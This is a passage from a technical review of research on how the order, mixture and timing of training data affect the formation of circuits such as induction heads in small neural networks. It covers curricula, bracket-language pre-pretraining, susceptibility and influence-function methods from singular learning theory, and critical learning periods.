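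The task is also unusually favourable. As LeDoux points out, any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains frequencies that the solution can use, and there is no reason to expect the same of sentences. Repeating an order also keeps the same 256 examples together in each batch. Shuffling the sequence of these batches without changing their contents would show how much of the effect comes from order, but LeDoux treats order and batch composition as a single intervention and leaves separating them to later work.

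LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for 83% to 89% of the size of the gradient accumulated over an epoch. This range includes the two runs that failed, so it indicates how much order disturbs training rather than how much the network learns from the order.

### Learning one task before another

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) examined circuits more directly. They trained a two-layer transformer on two conflicting tasks. Each input contained four strings of five symbols, each followed by a label, and then a fifth string without one. In some inputs every label was the first symbol of its string, and in others it was the last. The network had to infer from the four labelled strings which rule to apply to the fifth.

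Some networks saw the two tasks equally often throughout training. For others, copy-last made up 90% of the inputs at first, and its share fell gradually to 50%. With this shifting mixture, the networks from all 100 seeds learned to do both tasks on new inputs, compared with 22 of 100 with the constant mixture. Most of the other 78 networks fitted their training inputs without learning to tell the tasks apart on new ones.

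Bruijns and colleagues then compared the circuits of the successful networks. They replaced the output of the second layer's attention heads with its average, which removes input-specific information. In the constant-mixture networks, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last, so both tasks relied on these heads. In the shifting-mixture networks, accuracy fell to 2.1% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last.

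The researchers located the other route with a second test. They gave the networks inputs whose labels followed the wrong rule, then replaced one internal signal at a time with the same signal from a run with the right labels. Restoring the input to the second layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, recovered 89% of the lost accuracy on copy-last in the shifting-mixture networks but almost none in the constant-mixture networks.

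The separation helped when Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task. The constant-mixture networks also began refusing the other task for a while, but the shifting-mixture networks rarely did. Across many training settings, two-layer networks with more specialised parts showed less of this unwanted refusal, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation was weaker in four-layer networks, at −0.21.

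This is direct evidence that a training schedule can change a circuit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order, because copy-first made up about a third of the shifting mixture, averaged over the run, and half of the constant one. Bruijns and colleagues also tried constant mixtures of 15:85 and 85:15, with five seeds each, and all of these networks generalised, with little unwanted refusal. They suggest that an uneven mixture acts as an implicit curriculum, because the network learns the common task first and the rare one later. If they are right, the order in which the network learns the tasks is what matters, and a trainer can influence it through proportions as well as a schedule.

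Their second experiment does match total exposure to rule-breaking examples. A four-layer transformer learned to write short personal profiles in which five rules linked some of the details. One rule, for example, was that anyone named Alice must be a builder. In one schedule, profiles that broke a rule made up 40% of the data throughout. In a second, their share rose from 5% to 80%, and in a third it fell from 80% to 5%, with both averaging 40%. Every network then finished training on profiles that broke no rules.

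After this phase, all the networks followed the rules almost perfectly in profiles they wrote freely. When Bruijns and colleagues gave them prompts that triggered a particular rule, the networks trained on the rising schedule assigned less probability to violations than those trained on the constant one. The falling schedule did about as badly as a constant 80% of violations, although it had done better than the rising schedule just before the final phase. The early data evidently had a lasting effect, though whether networks are more sensitive to data at particular times is a separate question.

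The rising schedule also changed how the networks applied the rules. Their first layer attended more to the detail that triggers a rule, such as the name, and blocking this attention caused more violations than it did under the constant schedule. Because both schedules used the same profiles and the same total exposure, this is the clearest case of order affecting internal structure. The difference is one of degree, since both groups relied on attention in the early layers.

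### Starting with a bracket language

Staged training can also begin with a different kind of data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models briefly on formal languages, which are defined by exact rules, before training them on ordinary text, and called this first stage pre-pretraining. The most useful language consisted of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner but pairs may cross, as in ([)]. The paired brackets resemble words in a sentence that depend on other words some distance away.

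Without pre-pretraining, a model with one billion weights needed 1.63 billion tokens of text to reach a certain loss. After pre-pretraining on brackets, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, including the brackets, which is 33% fewer. In experiments with a smaller model, 500 steps of pre-pretraining on brackets were enough, and much longer pre-pretraining did harm. Pre-pretraining on random strings made the model worse. Strings that matched the bracket language's statistics for single tokens, pairs and triples, but didn't follow its rule, helped less than the language itself.

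Hu and colleagues then looked for signs that the model had reused circuits from the bracket stage on text. After the bracket stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved performance on brackets. They then trained the full model on text and replaced the output of the heads outside that half with its average. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with this half of its heads than with the other half or with random selections of the same size, though not as well as with all of them.

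The result is good evidence that heads formed on brackets remained useful for English. It doesn't establish that the brackets had to come first, because Hu and colleagues didn't test mixing brackets and text throughout training, and they acknowledge that mixing might work better. Qin and colleagues found a related transfer without staging the data: sentences that networks only had to repeat affected the rule they learned for forming questions. The reuse of heads also doesn't show that a model trained only on text handles grammar differently. Testing that would require comparing the two models' circuits.

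### The same phases in different orders

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, worked at a larger scale, training Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random, and the other three were sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, and by verb variety. These models had 14 million to 410 million weights. At one billion weights, they compared only random order and verb variety.

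To compare how training progressed, Elgaar and Amiri computed 14 measures of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then used a hidden Markov model, a type of statistical model, to assign each checkpoint to one of five phases. The models with 14 million weights went through a shared sequence of phases under all four data orders, but the time they spent in each phase depended on the order.

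This finding supports the view that order mainly affects the pace of training, but the method could miss changes in mechanism. The measures summarise the weights so coarsely that two networks could have similar values but different circuits. Elgaar and Amiri also fitted one model to all the runs together, which makes the phases comparable but requires the same five categories to describe every run.

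The models' abilities did differ. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on questions about quantifiers by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order in a small model removed much of the gain, so the direction of sorting had some effect. But sorting also rearranged the subject matter; for example, the word-frequency order placed more computer code early in training. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from that of topic.

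In the smaller models, random order led to noisier gradients and a late deterioration of the output layer, which the sorted orders largely avoided. These differences had narrowed at 410 million weights. The linear example suggests that order should matter less in larger networks, but Elgaar and Amiri more specifically attribute the differences to the output layers of small models, which they say have too little capacity for the distributions they need to represent.

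*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports a similar regularity in behaviour. Skills emerged in a fairly consistent order across several model families with different training data and 410 million to 13 billion weights. This fits the broader argument that networks tend to converge on similar solutions, but models that learn a skill at the same point could still carry it out differently.

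### Conditions for a change in mechanism

Order has mattered most when the general solution was hard to find from the ordinary mixture. In LeDoux's sparse version of modular addition, the network trained on reshuffled data memorised its examples, but with a smaller modulus and denser data, a one-layer network found the general solution in each of three orders. On the two copying tasks, most networks trained on an even mixture never learned to tell the tasks apart, and learning one task first gave them a way to do so. In the profile experiment, order still changed the circuit even though every schedule led to good performance, but the change was smaller.

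All of these networks had one to four layers and only a few rules to learn. LeDoux leaves open whether the effects survive in large models that learn many things at once, as do Bruijns and colleagues. There is little evidence on such models because, as Bruijns and colleagues note, researchers have not explored in much detail how circuits depend on the curriculum. The prefix-matching score for induction heads takes little compute, and applying it to checkpoints like those of Elgaar and Amiri could show whether models that pass through the same phases also form the same heads.

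## How can one measure which data drives which structure?

Each experiment so far tested one property of the data by training new networks, which would be impractical for every combination of training example and attention head. Baker, Hoogland, Murfet and Wang developed an alternative that uses a single trained network and estimates how each part of it would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards any given example. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from physics, where researchers study the inside of a material by applying a weak field and measuring the response.

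### Weights near the trained network

The method considers many settings of the weights close to the trained ones. If w* is the trained setting, the local posterior gives each setting w a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours low loss, where n is the number of examples and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly the loss counts. The second term keeps w near w*, and γ controls how strongly. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss and narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply.

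An observable is a function φ(w) of the weights. Its average under the local posterior, written ⟨φ⟩, describes some aspect of the network around w*. To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues vary only that head's weights and hold the rest at their trained values. Their observable is the resulting increase in loss, L(w) − L(w*). Its average, multiplied by nβ, estimates the head's local learning coefficient, so a change in the average is roughly a change in the complexity of what the head has learned.

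### Why the response equals a covariance

Suppose a small fraction h of the training data is replaced by copies of one example, z. The loss becomes

L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h ℓ_z(w) = L(w) + h f(w), where f(w) = ℓ_z(w) − L(w)

This multiplies each setting's share of the posterior by exp(−nβh f(w)), which is about 1 − nβh f(w) when h is small. Settings that predict z well gain probability, and settings that predict it badly lose some. Probabilities must still sum to 1, so we divide by the average of these factors, 1 − nβh⟨f⟩. To first order, each probability has now changed by a factor of

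1 − nβh (f(w) − ⟨f⟩)

Averaging φ with the new probabilities gives

⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh (⟨φf⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨f⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and f. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average changes with h, divided by nβ by convention, so

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L]

The right-hand side involves only the posterior for the original data, so one can predict the response to a data change without making the change, by measuring how φ and the loss on z vary together.

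For example, take four equally likely settings of the weights:

| Setting | φ | ℓ_z − L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | −0.035 |

The covariance is −0.035 − (0.25 × 0) = −0.035, so χ = +0.035. Giving z more weight raises the average of φ, because it favours settings 3 and 4, where z has a low loss and φ is high.

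With nβh = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.0035, and recalculating the probabilities exactly gives the same figure to four decimal places. With nβh = 5, it predicts a rise of 0.175, but the true rise is 0.114. The predicted rise would take the average to 0.425, higher than φ in any of the four settings. The prediction is reliable only in the linear regime, where the change in the data is small.

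If φ is the excess loss of a head, a positive χ means that changes to the head that make z more probable tend to make the network worse overall. Baker and colleagues interpret a positive χ as a sign that the head suppresses z, and a negative χ as a sign that it helps to predict z. The signs are relative to each head's average over all tokens, which they subtract first. In a preliminary check, they found no simple relation between these signs and the more usual test for suppression, which measures a component's direct effect on the output scores. "Suppression" is therefore an interpretation of the covariance, and other methods may not support it.

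### The response matrix

Repeating the calculation for many observables and tokens gives the response matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each token. The susceptibility for a shift towards a whole category of text, such as computer code, is the average of χ over tokens drawn from that category. The single-token responses are therefore enough to predict the effect of any small change in the data's proportions.

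Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate the matrix with a simulated magnet whose layout is known. The magnet is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall divides the right half into an upper and a lower room, both open to the left half. Elliott and Murfet placed two probes in each of the three regions and computed the covariance between each probe's spin and the total spin of each region. Each probe's covariance with its own region was about 25 to 41. Probes in the left half had covariances of about 13 to 15 with the nearer room and 3 to 4 with the farther one. Probes in the two rooms had covariances of about 11 to 16 with the left half but at most about 1 with the other room, so one can infer the wall from the covariances alone.

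In a similar simulation, with two halves separated by a wall with a small gap, the result depended heavily on temperature. At intermediate temperatures, a probe's covariance with its own half reached at least 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the critical temperature, where distant spins become correlated, the two covariances were almost equal, even though the wall was still there. The choice of β could similarly hide structure in a neural network, where researchers have no known layout to check the result against.

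### Separating the induction circuit from other heads

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer, attention-only transformer from the earlier work on developmental stages. It has 3 million weights and eight heads in each layer. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and estimated a susceptibility for each pair of head and token.

They then analysed each layer with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation in the responses, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Each pattern, or component, gives every head a number called a loading, whose sign shows which heads respond together and which respond in opposite directions.

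The first component explained 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All the heads had similar loadings on it. In the data, it mainly separated tokens that start words from tokens that end them. Baker and colleagues interpret this as the model having learned to divide text into words.

The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. Five heads had positive loadings: the two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. Earlier experiments that disabled heads had identified the same five as the circuit. The other eleven heads had negative loadings. On the data side, the component contrasted word endings with induction patterns. Baker and colleagues define an induction pattern as a repeated pair of tokens whose second token follows the first no more than 5% of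 the time in general.

The analysis was almost certain to divide the heads into two groups, because principal components are at right angles to each other. If the first has similar loadings on every head, the second must have positive loadings on some heads and negative loadings on others. But there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and in both layers the division matched the known circuit. The heads with positive loadings also formed the induction circuit in all four seeds that Baker and colleagues examined. This is good evidence that the responses contain information about the circuit.

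It is less clear whether the method would reveal an unfamiliar circuit. The researchers could recognise the second component because they already knew which heads to expect. The third, which had a strong negative loading on closing brackets, was harder to interpret. Earlier work had linked three of its five positively loaded heads to bracket matching, but the role of at least one of the other two was unclear. The components of interest also account for very little of the variation, so they depend on small differences between heads that sampling errors could obscure.

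Baker and colleagues checked whether the susceptibilities merely repeated simpler measurements. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on each token, or with the change in that loss after disabling a head. They therefore add information, but the simpler measurements can't be used to confirm individual entries in the matrix.

### Influence on another example

The observable can also be the loss on another example, z′. The susceptibility then describes how giving z more weight would change the network's predictions on z′. This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to individual trained networks. Up to conventions about centring, it is

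BIF(z, z′) = −β Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′]

The losses on two passages that both require copying a rare name might have a positive covariance, because parameter changes that harm one prediction also harm the other. The BIF would then be negative, so giving the first passage more weight in training should lower the loss on the second.

Older influence functions estimate the same kind of effect from the gradients at w* and the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

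−∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(w*)

Elliott and Murfet show that when H has an inverse, this expression divided by nβ agrees with the susceptibility to leading order as nβ grows. In a neural network, however, some weight changes don't change the loss, so H generally has no inverse, and computing one for a large model is impractical anyway. The covariance avoids both problems, and Kreer and colleagues report that the BIF matches the best classical methods and scales better with model size. The BIF links data to outputs but doesn't identify which part of the network is responsible, so studying structure still requires observables tied to components.

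### Drawing the samples

Nobody can average over every setting of 3 million weights, so researchers draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It resembles ordinary training, with an added pull towards the trained weights and added random noise. For a head with weights v, each step is

v ← v − (ε/2) [nβ g(v) + γ(v − v*)] + noise of variance ε

where g(v) is the gradient of the loss on a small batch and ε is the step size. Researchers record φ and the loss on each token along the way, then compute their covariance. Each head needs a separate run with the rest of the network frozen, which Baker and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

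For these single-head observables, Elliott and Murfet also use a run in which all the weights can move. This run supplies a baseline, because a shift in the data changes the probability of every weight setting, including those outside the frozen slice. The estimates still contain an unknown scale factor for each head. Dividing a head's responses by their standard deviation removes this factor, but also removes real differences in how strongly heads respond. The standardised matrix can therefore show which tokens a head responds to most, but not whether one head is more sensitive to data than another.

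SGLD is exact only in the limit of very small steps. Suppose that the posterior in some direction is a bell curve with variance 1/a. Even with exact gradients, SGLD settles at a variance of

1 / (a(1 − εa/4))

When εa = 0.4, this is 11% too large, and noise from small batches increases it further. Steep directions have a larger a and therefore a larger relative error than flat ones, so the bias can change the pattern of responses as well as their size. Smaller steps reduce the bias but make successive samples more alike, so a reliable average takes longer. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation. They say the effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates is poorly understood, and that averaging over several runs only partly solves the problem of correlated samples.

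Using a finite dataset in place of the full data distribution introduces a separate error. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026), Elliott and Murfet prove that the estimators are consistent and asymptotically unbiased, meaning that the estimate converges to the true susceptibility and its average error goes to zero as n grows and β shrinks, with nβ still growing. The theorem applies to large n. It also assumes exact averages under the posterior for the finite dataset, so it doesn't cover SGLD's errors.

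### Does a posterior describe gradient descent?

Even a perfectly estimated susceptibility describes how a probability distribution over weights responds to data, whereas SGD produces one setting of the weights, by a path that depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the order of the data. The ordinary posterior for a fixed dataset doesn't depend on that order, so it can't account for LeDoux's finding that order affected which frequencies a network used for modular addition. The local posterior can reflect order only through w*, the point where training ended.

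Researchers have looked for conditions under which SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate as moving towards a minimum and then bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate samples from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the condition that gradient noise should be the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. In practice, the noise is uneven because gradients usually vary more across examples for some weights than for others.

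*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often SGD reached a particular function when training a network to zero error, and compared this with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. Across several architectures and datasets, the two correlated well, including among the small group of functions that SGD found most often, though there were smaller differences that depended on the optimiser.

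This result is early support for treating SGD as roughly Bayesian, but it compares only the functions that networks compute. Two networks that compute the same function with different circuits count as the same outcome, so the result doesn't establish that SGD and the posterior favour the same circuits. The comparison also uses the posterior as a whole, whereas a susceptibility depends on the posterior's shape near one trained network.

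Joar Skalse, a co-author of that study, used its results in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) to defend the theory against this objection, arguing that gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. Skalse's main criticism is that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function or good generalisation, because the relationship depends on how the weights encode functions. As an example, Skalse gives a polynomial model in which an intuitively complicated function has many equivalent weight settings and a simple one has few.

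Murfet was unsure about the details of the example but agreed that such a model could exist. Murfet accepted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks generalise well on natural data. Murfet also thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning was probably larger than Skalse believed. In a separate discussion, Murfet called the link between sudden changes during training and phase transitions in the posterior "not obvious", but suggested that the same critical points of the loss may shape both.

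Another participant in the debate argued that the gap matters more than many people realise, because networks sometimes memorise modular addition even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that memorisation also has some posterior probability, so it should happen occasionally. The useful test would be to check whether networks memorise more often than that probability implies.

The derivation of χ makes no assumption about simplicity, so Skalse's criticism doesn't affect it. The criticism does weaken the inference that a head with a lower learning coefficient will generalise better. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that SLT's approximations may have very large errors for high-dimensional networks with finite data. Such errors would make it harder to interpret ⟨φ⟩ as complexity, but they wouldn't affect the covariance formula, which holds for any posterior.

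Newer work suggests a closer connection between SGD and the Bayesian posterior late in training. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that, under reasonable settings, if SGD reaches a local steady state, its distribution is effectively a posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for which regions SGD can easily reach. This result is for plain SGD, whereas developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

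The theory behind the learning coefficient also assumes that training ends exactly at a minimum, which it rarely does. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) argues that this may not be a serious problem. Once noise prevents SGD from reducing the loss further on average, many nearby parameter settings are effectively equivalent for SGD, and similar reasoning should apply. This argument is plausible but doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

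### What retraining can settle

One can test susceptibilities directly by changing the data according to their predictions and retraining the network. For instance, one could give more weight to tokens whose susceptibilities predict a stronger induction circuit, and compare the circuit's strength with that in networks trained with the same extra weight on randomly chosen tokens. With enough seeds, this would show whether the prediction holds for that change, architecture and optimiser. A method that kept passing such tests would be useful even if the theoretical dispute remained open.

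Success would not prove that SGD is Bayesian, however, because extra weight on tokens that copying predicts well should encourage copying under almost any method that lowers the loss. A more informative experiment would also test whether choosing tokens by susceptibility works better than a simple hand-written rule, like the one Şahin and colleagues used to suppress induction.

A prediction could fail because the SGLD estimates are wrong, the data change is too large for a linear prediction, or SGD responds differently from the posterior. Sampling again with smaller steps and retraining with a smaller data change would help to separate these explanations. Measuring the new circuit with prefix-matching scores or by disabling heads would also help, because a second round of SGLD could repeat the errors of the first.

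Retraining can't realistically check every entry in the response matrix. The effect of one token among millions is probably much smaller than the difference between two seeds, so experiments have to change many tokens at once, and errors in individual entries may cancel in the combined effect. Kreer and colleagues' comparisons with retrained networks are further limited because they test predictions about outputs, not the responses of individual heads.

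The timing is also mismatched, because susceptibilities measured at the end of training describe a network whose circuits have already formed, while retraining from scratch exposes the network to the altered data before those circuits exist. Continuing training from w* on the altered data would test the local prediction more closely, though it may not show much about how to influence a circuit while it is forming.

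## When during training does a change in the data have an effect?

Researchers can compute susceptibilities at any checkpoint, so they can track how a network's sensitivity to an example changes as it learns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tracked this change with the Bayesian influence function (BIF). They argue that one example can help a network learn another early in training and hinder it later. If so, the same data change could have opposite effects at different times.

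### How influence can change sign

Suppose that a network is moving from one solution to another. In singular learning theory, the posterior at such a moment is split between two regions of weights, called phases. Let π_U and π_V be the shares of phases U and V, which add up to 1. Let Δᵢ be the average loss on example i in phase U minus its average loss in phase V, and define Δⱼ in the same way for example j. The covariance of the two losses is then

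Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = π_U Cov_U(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_V Cov_V(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_U π_V Δᵢ Δⱼ

The first two terms average the covariances within each phase. The last term is the between-phase covariance, which arises because both losses change when the weights switch phase. For example, let Δᵢ = 2 and Δⱼ = 1.5, so that V predicts both examples better, and let the covariance within each phase be −0.2.

| Share of U / share of V | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Covariance | Influence |
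|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 95% / 5% | −0.2 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 50% / 50% | −0.2 | +0.75 | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| 5% / 95% | −0.2 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

Influence is minus the covariance, so a negative influence means that giving i more weight lowers the loss on j. Here, giving i more weight slightly raises the loss on j at first, lowers it most halfway through the transition, and slightly raises it again afterwards. The sign flips when V's share reaches about 7%. If V predicted i better but j worse, the between-phase part of the covariance would be negative, and giving i more weight would raise the loss on j most during the transition.

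The within-phase covariances can also differ between the phases, and the influence then settles at a new value after the transition. The between-phase part is largest for examples whose losses differ most between the phases, so a peak in influence can indicate which examples a transition affects most.

The sampler stays close to a checkpoint, so it can detect the between-phase part only if both phases are in the region it samples. Lee and colleagues also call the link between Bayesian learning and SGD the main theoretical gap in their work.

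### Dogs, cats and sparrows

The first test of the idea used a task where the stages of learning are known. A two-layer linear network learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat and a sparrow. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

This order follows from the data. Each distinction corresponds to a pattern of features with strength s in the data. Its strength in the network grows from a small starting value g₀ as

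g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

where τ sets the pace of learning. The pattern reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/g₀ − 1), so stronger patterns form earlier. Broad distinctions such as animal versus plant are stronger because they involve more of the examples.

While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow. When it began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made learning about the sparrow harder. A likely reason is that the network still gave similar answers for all animals, so extra weight on the dog pulled its answer for the sparrow towards the features of mammals. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the two groups separated.

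To check this, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared its losses on the other examples with the original network's throughout training. The differences changed in a similar way to the BIF and to a formula derived for this network. The match with the BIF is weaker evidence than it appears, because the plotted BIF used the sampler settings that made it correlate best with the retraining results. The formula did not depend on those settings.

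They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at different points in training. Removing it near step 3,000 did the most harm to learning about the cat, while removing it near step 6,000 helped most. For the sparrow, the most sensitive period came earlier. The experiment shows directly that timing matters, but it measures the loss only during those 100 epochs, so it doesn't show whether the network was still different later.

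### Giving repeated text more weight

Influence also changed over time in the Pythia model with 14 million weights. Very early in training, opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but they soon began to hinder this learning. Lee and colleagues also trained their own copy of the model, saving it every 100 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. The influence between repeated tokens in different sequences grew sharply as induction heads formed. The heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the BIF was not an early sign of the heads in this case.

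The most direct test of timing used a transformer with 3 million weights, trained for 15,000 steps. During one 500-step window in each run, the researchers quadrupled the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair. All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

| Window with extra weight | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Heads form at about step 7,000 |
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | Heads form late or fail to become stable |
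| 2,000–2,500 | Similar to no extra weight, but the score stays high for longer after its peak |
| 3,000–3,500 | Heads form earlier |
| 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | The score rises sharply during the window, and heads form as early as step 5,000 |

In the run without extra weight, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then more quickly. As Lee and colleagues had predicted, extra weight hurt while the BIF was still relatively high and helped once it was falling quickly.

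This is good evidence that timing can matter, since nothing else differed between the runs. But the runs all shared one set of initial weights, so the best window might vary between seeds. There was also no comparison run with extra weight on random tokens, so some of the early harm might come from larger gradients rather than from repeated text. The extra weight might also have strengthened a simpler rule about which tokens commonly follow each other. Small transformers learn this rule first, and many repeated pairs are common pairs.

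Every window ended before the heads would normally have formed, so the experiment shows that a change can come too early but doesn't test whether one can come too late. Later windows generally worked better, so almost any quantity that fell steadily over those steps would have predicted the results about as well as the BIF.

The best window may also depend on the strength of the change, and Lee and colleagues tried only a factor of 4. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied the starting point and proportion of specialised data in language-model training and found that the best proportion depended heavily on the starting point.

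*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates how much each training sample contributed to particular attention heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. During the period when induction heads normally form, duplicating the most influential samples sped up the process and ignoring them slowed it down. These samples made up at most 10% of the data, and many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML. Changing the same number of random samples had little effect.

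The influential samples were spread evenly through the training data, with no cluster around the transition. When the researchers replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random samples. They conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation and that influential samples speed this up.

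However, this experiment changed where the samples came from and always showed them to the network in the same window, whereas Lee and colleagues changed when the network received the extra weight. The results can both be true if useful text is available throughout training but the network's response to it depends on what it has already learned.

### Waiting for the other parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues ran clamping experiments, which held chosen internal signals fixed during training. Their results suggest why extra weight might do little at the start. If researchers supply every part of a circuit but one, they can see how quickly the remaining part forms on its own.

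Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into three parts: the previous-token head, matching and copying. In ordinary training, the abrupt improvement took about 200,000 iterations to appear, compared with about 75,000 when they supplied the previous-token head ready-made. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly, without a plateau.

They explain this with a model in which the parts multiply together. In its simplest form, three numbers a, b and c have to reach a product of 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at a rate proportional to

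(1 − abc) bc

If all three numbers are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c have already reached 1, it is 0.9. Multiplying the loss by 4 at the start raises the rate only from 0.01 to 0.04, so the extra weight has a much larger effect once the other parts have begun to form. This could explain why an early change has little effect, but not why it would do harm.

The data also affects which part of the circuit delays its formation. Increasing the number of different characters in the task slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. A data change meant to make the circuit form sooner would therefore need to target whichever part is currently slowest to form.

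### Critical periods

The idea that early data can have irreversible effects is older than this work on circuits. In biology, a critical period is a stage of development when a temporary problem, such as a cataract in infancy, can cause permanent impairment. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained a network on blurred images for some number of epochs, then on clear images for another 160.

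If the images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors. Blurring the images for 40 epochs at different points in training did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while late blurring had little or no effect. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate can't fully explain it.

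The type of change also mattered. Networks recovered fully from training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail.

They also found signs of a change in internal structure. They estimated how strongly the network relied on each layer using Fisher information, which measures how much small changes to the weights affect the output. The network relied most on the middle layers when the images were clear, but on the top layer when they were blurred. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the balance hardly changed if it ended late. This is stronger evidence of a lasting structural effect than accuracy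 alone, though it doesn't identify a circuit.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) replicated the loss of accuracy in another image classifier. It also reproduced a related effect without blurring, in which networks that first trained on only 1,000 images ended with lower accuracy, even after 160 epochs on the full dataset.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a critical period for an identifiable structure in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This attention pattern normally appears abruptly after about 20,000 training steps, and the model gets better at judging grammar soon afterwards. The researchers penalized the pattern and removed the penalty at different times during training.

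Suppressing the pattern with a penalty for 3,000 steps slightly lowered the average loss over three seeds after 100,000 steps, to 1.75 from 1.77 for ordinary training, but the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Suppressing it throughout training raised the loss to 2.02 and lowered accuracy on grammar questions from 74% to 67%. At about 6,000 steps, models under the penalty began to learn an alternative strategy. If the penalty continued well beyond that point, the grammatical heads never formed in the usual abrupt way, even after the penalty ended. Removing the penalty while models were switching to the alternative strategy produced the worst models.

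Here a temporary change determined which structure formed, but the change was to the loss function, and a change to the data might not affect the heads as directly. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) also studies a change to something other than the data, in this case weight decay in a simplified model of a transformer. Weight decay applied within a certain window of training steers the model towards reasoning rather than memorising, while the same total amount applied outside the window has almost no effect.

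### After normal data resume

Some effects of timing disappear with further training. In the experiments by Chen, Luo and Pan, duplicating or ignoring samples changed when induction heads formed, but both groups of models eventually reached similar induction scores. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, extra weight in an early window could leave the network without stable induction heads after 13,500 or more steps of ordinary training, though a longer run might have produced them.

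Evidence on behaviour is also mixed. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) estimated how much each batch affected the final model. Influence was very high at the start of training, fell to a low level, then rose again towards the end. Late data has an advantage because less training follows that could overwrite its effects.

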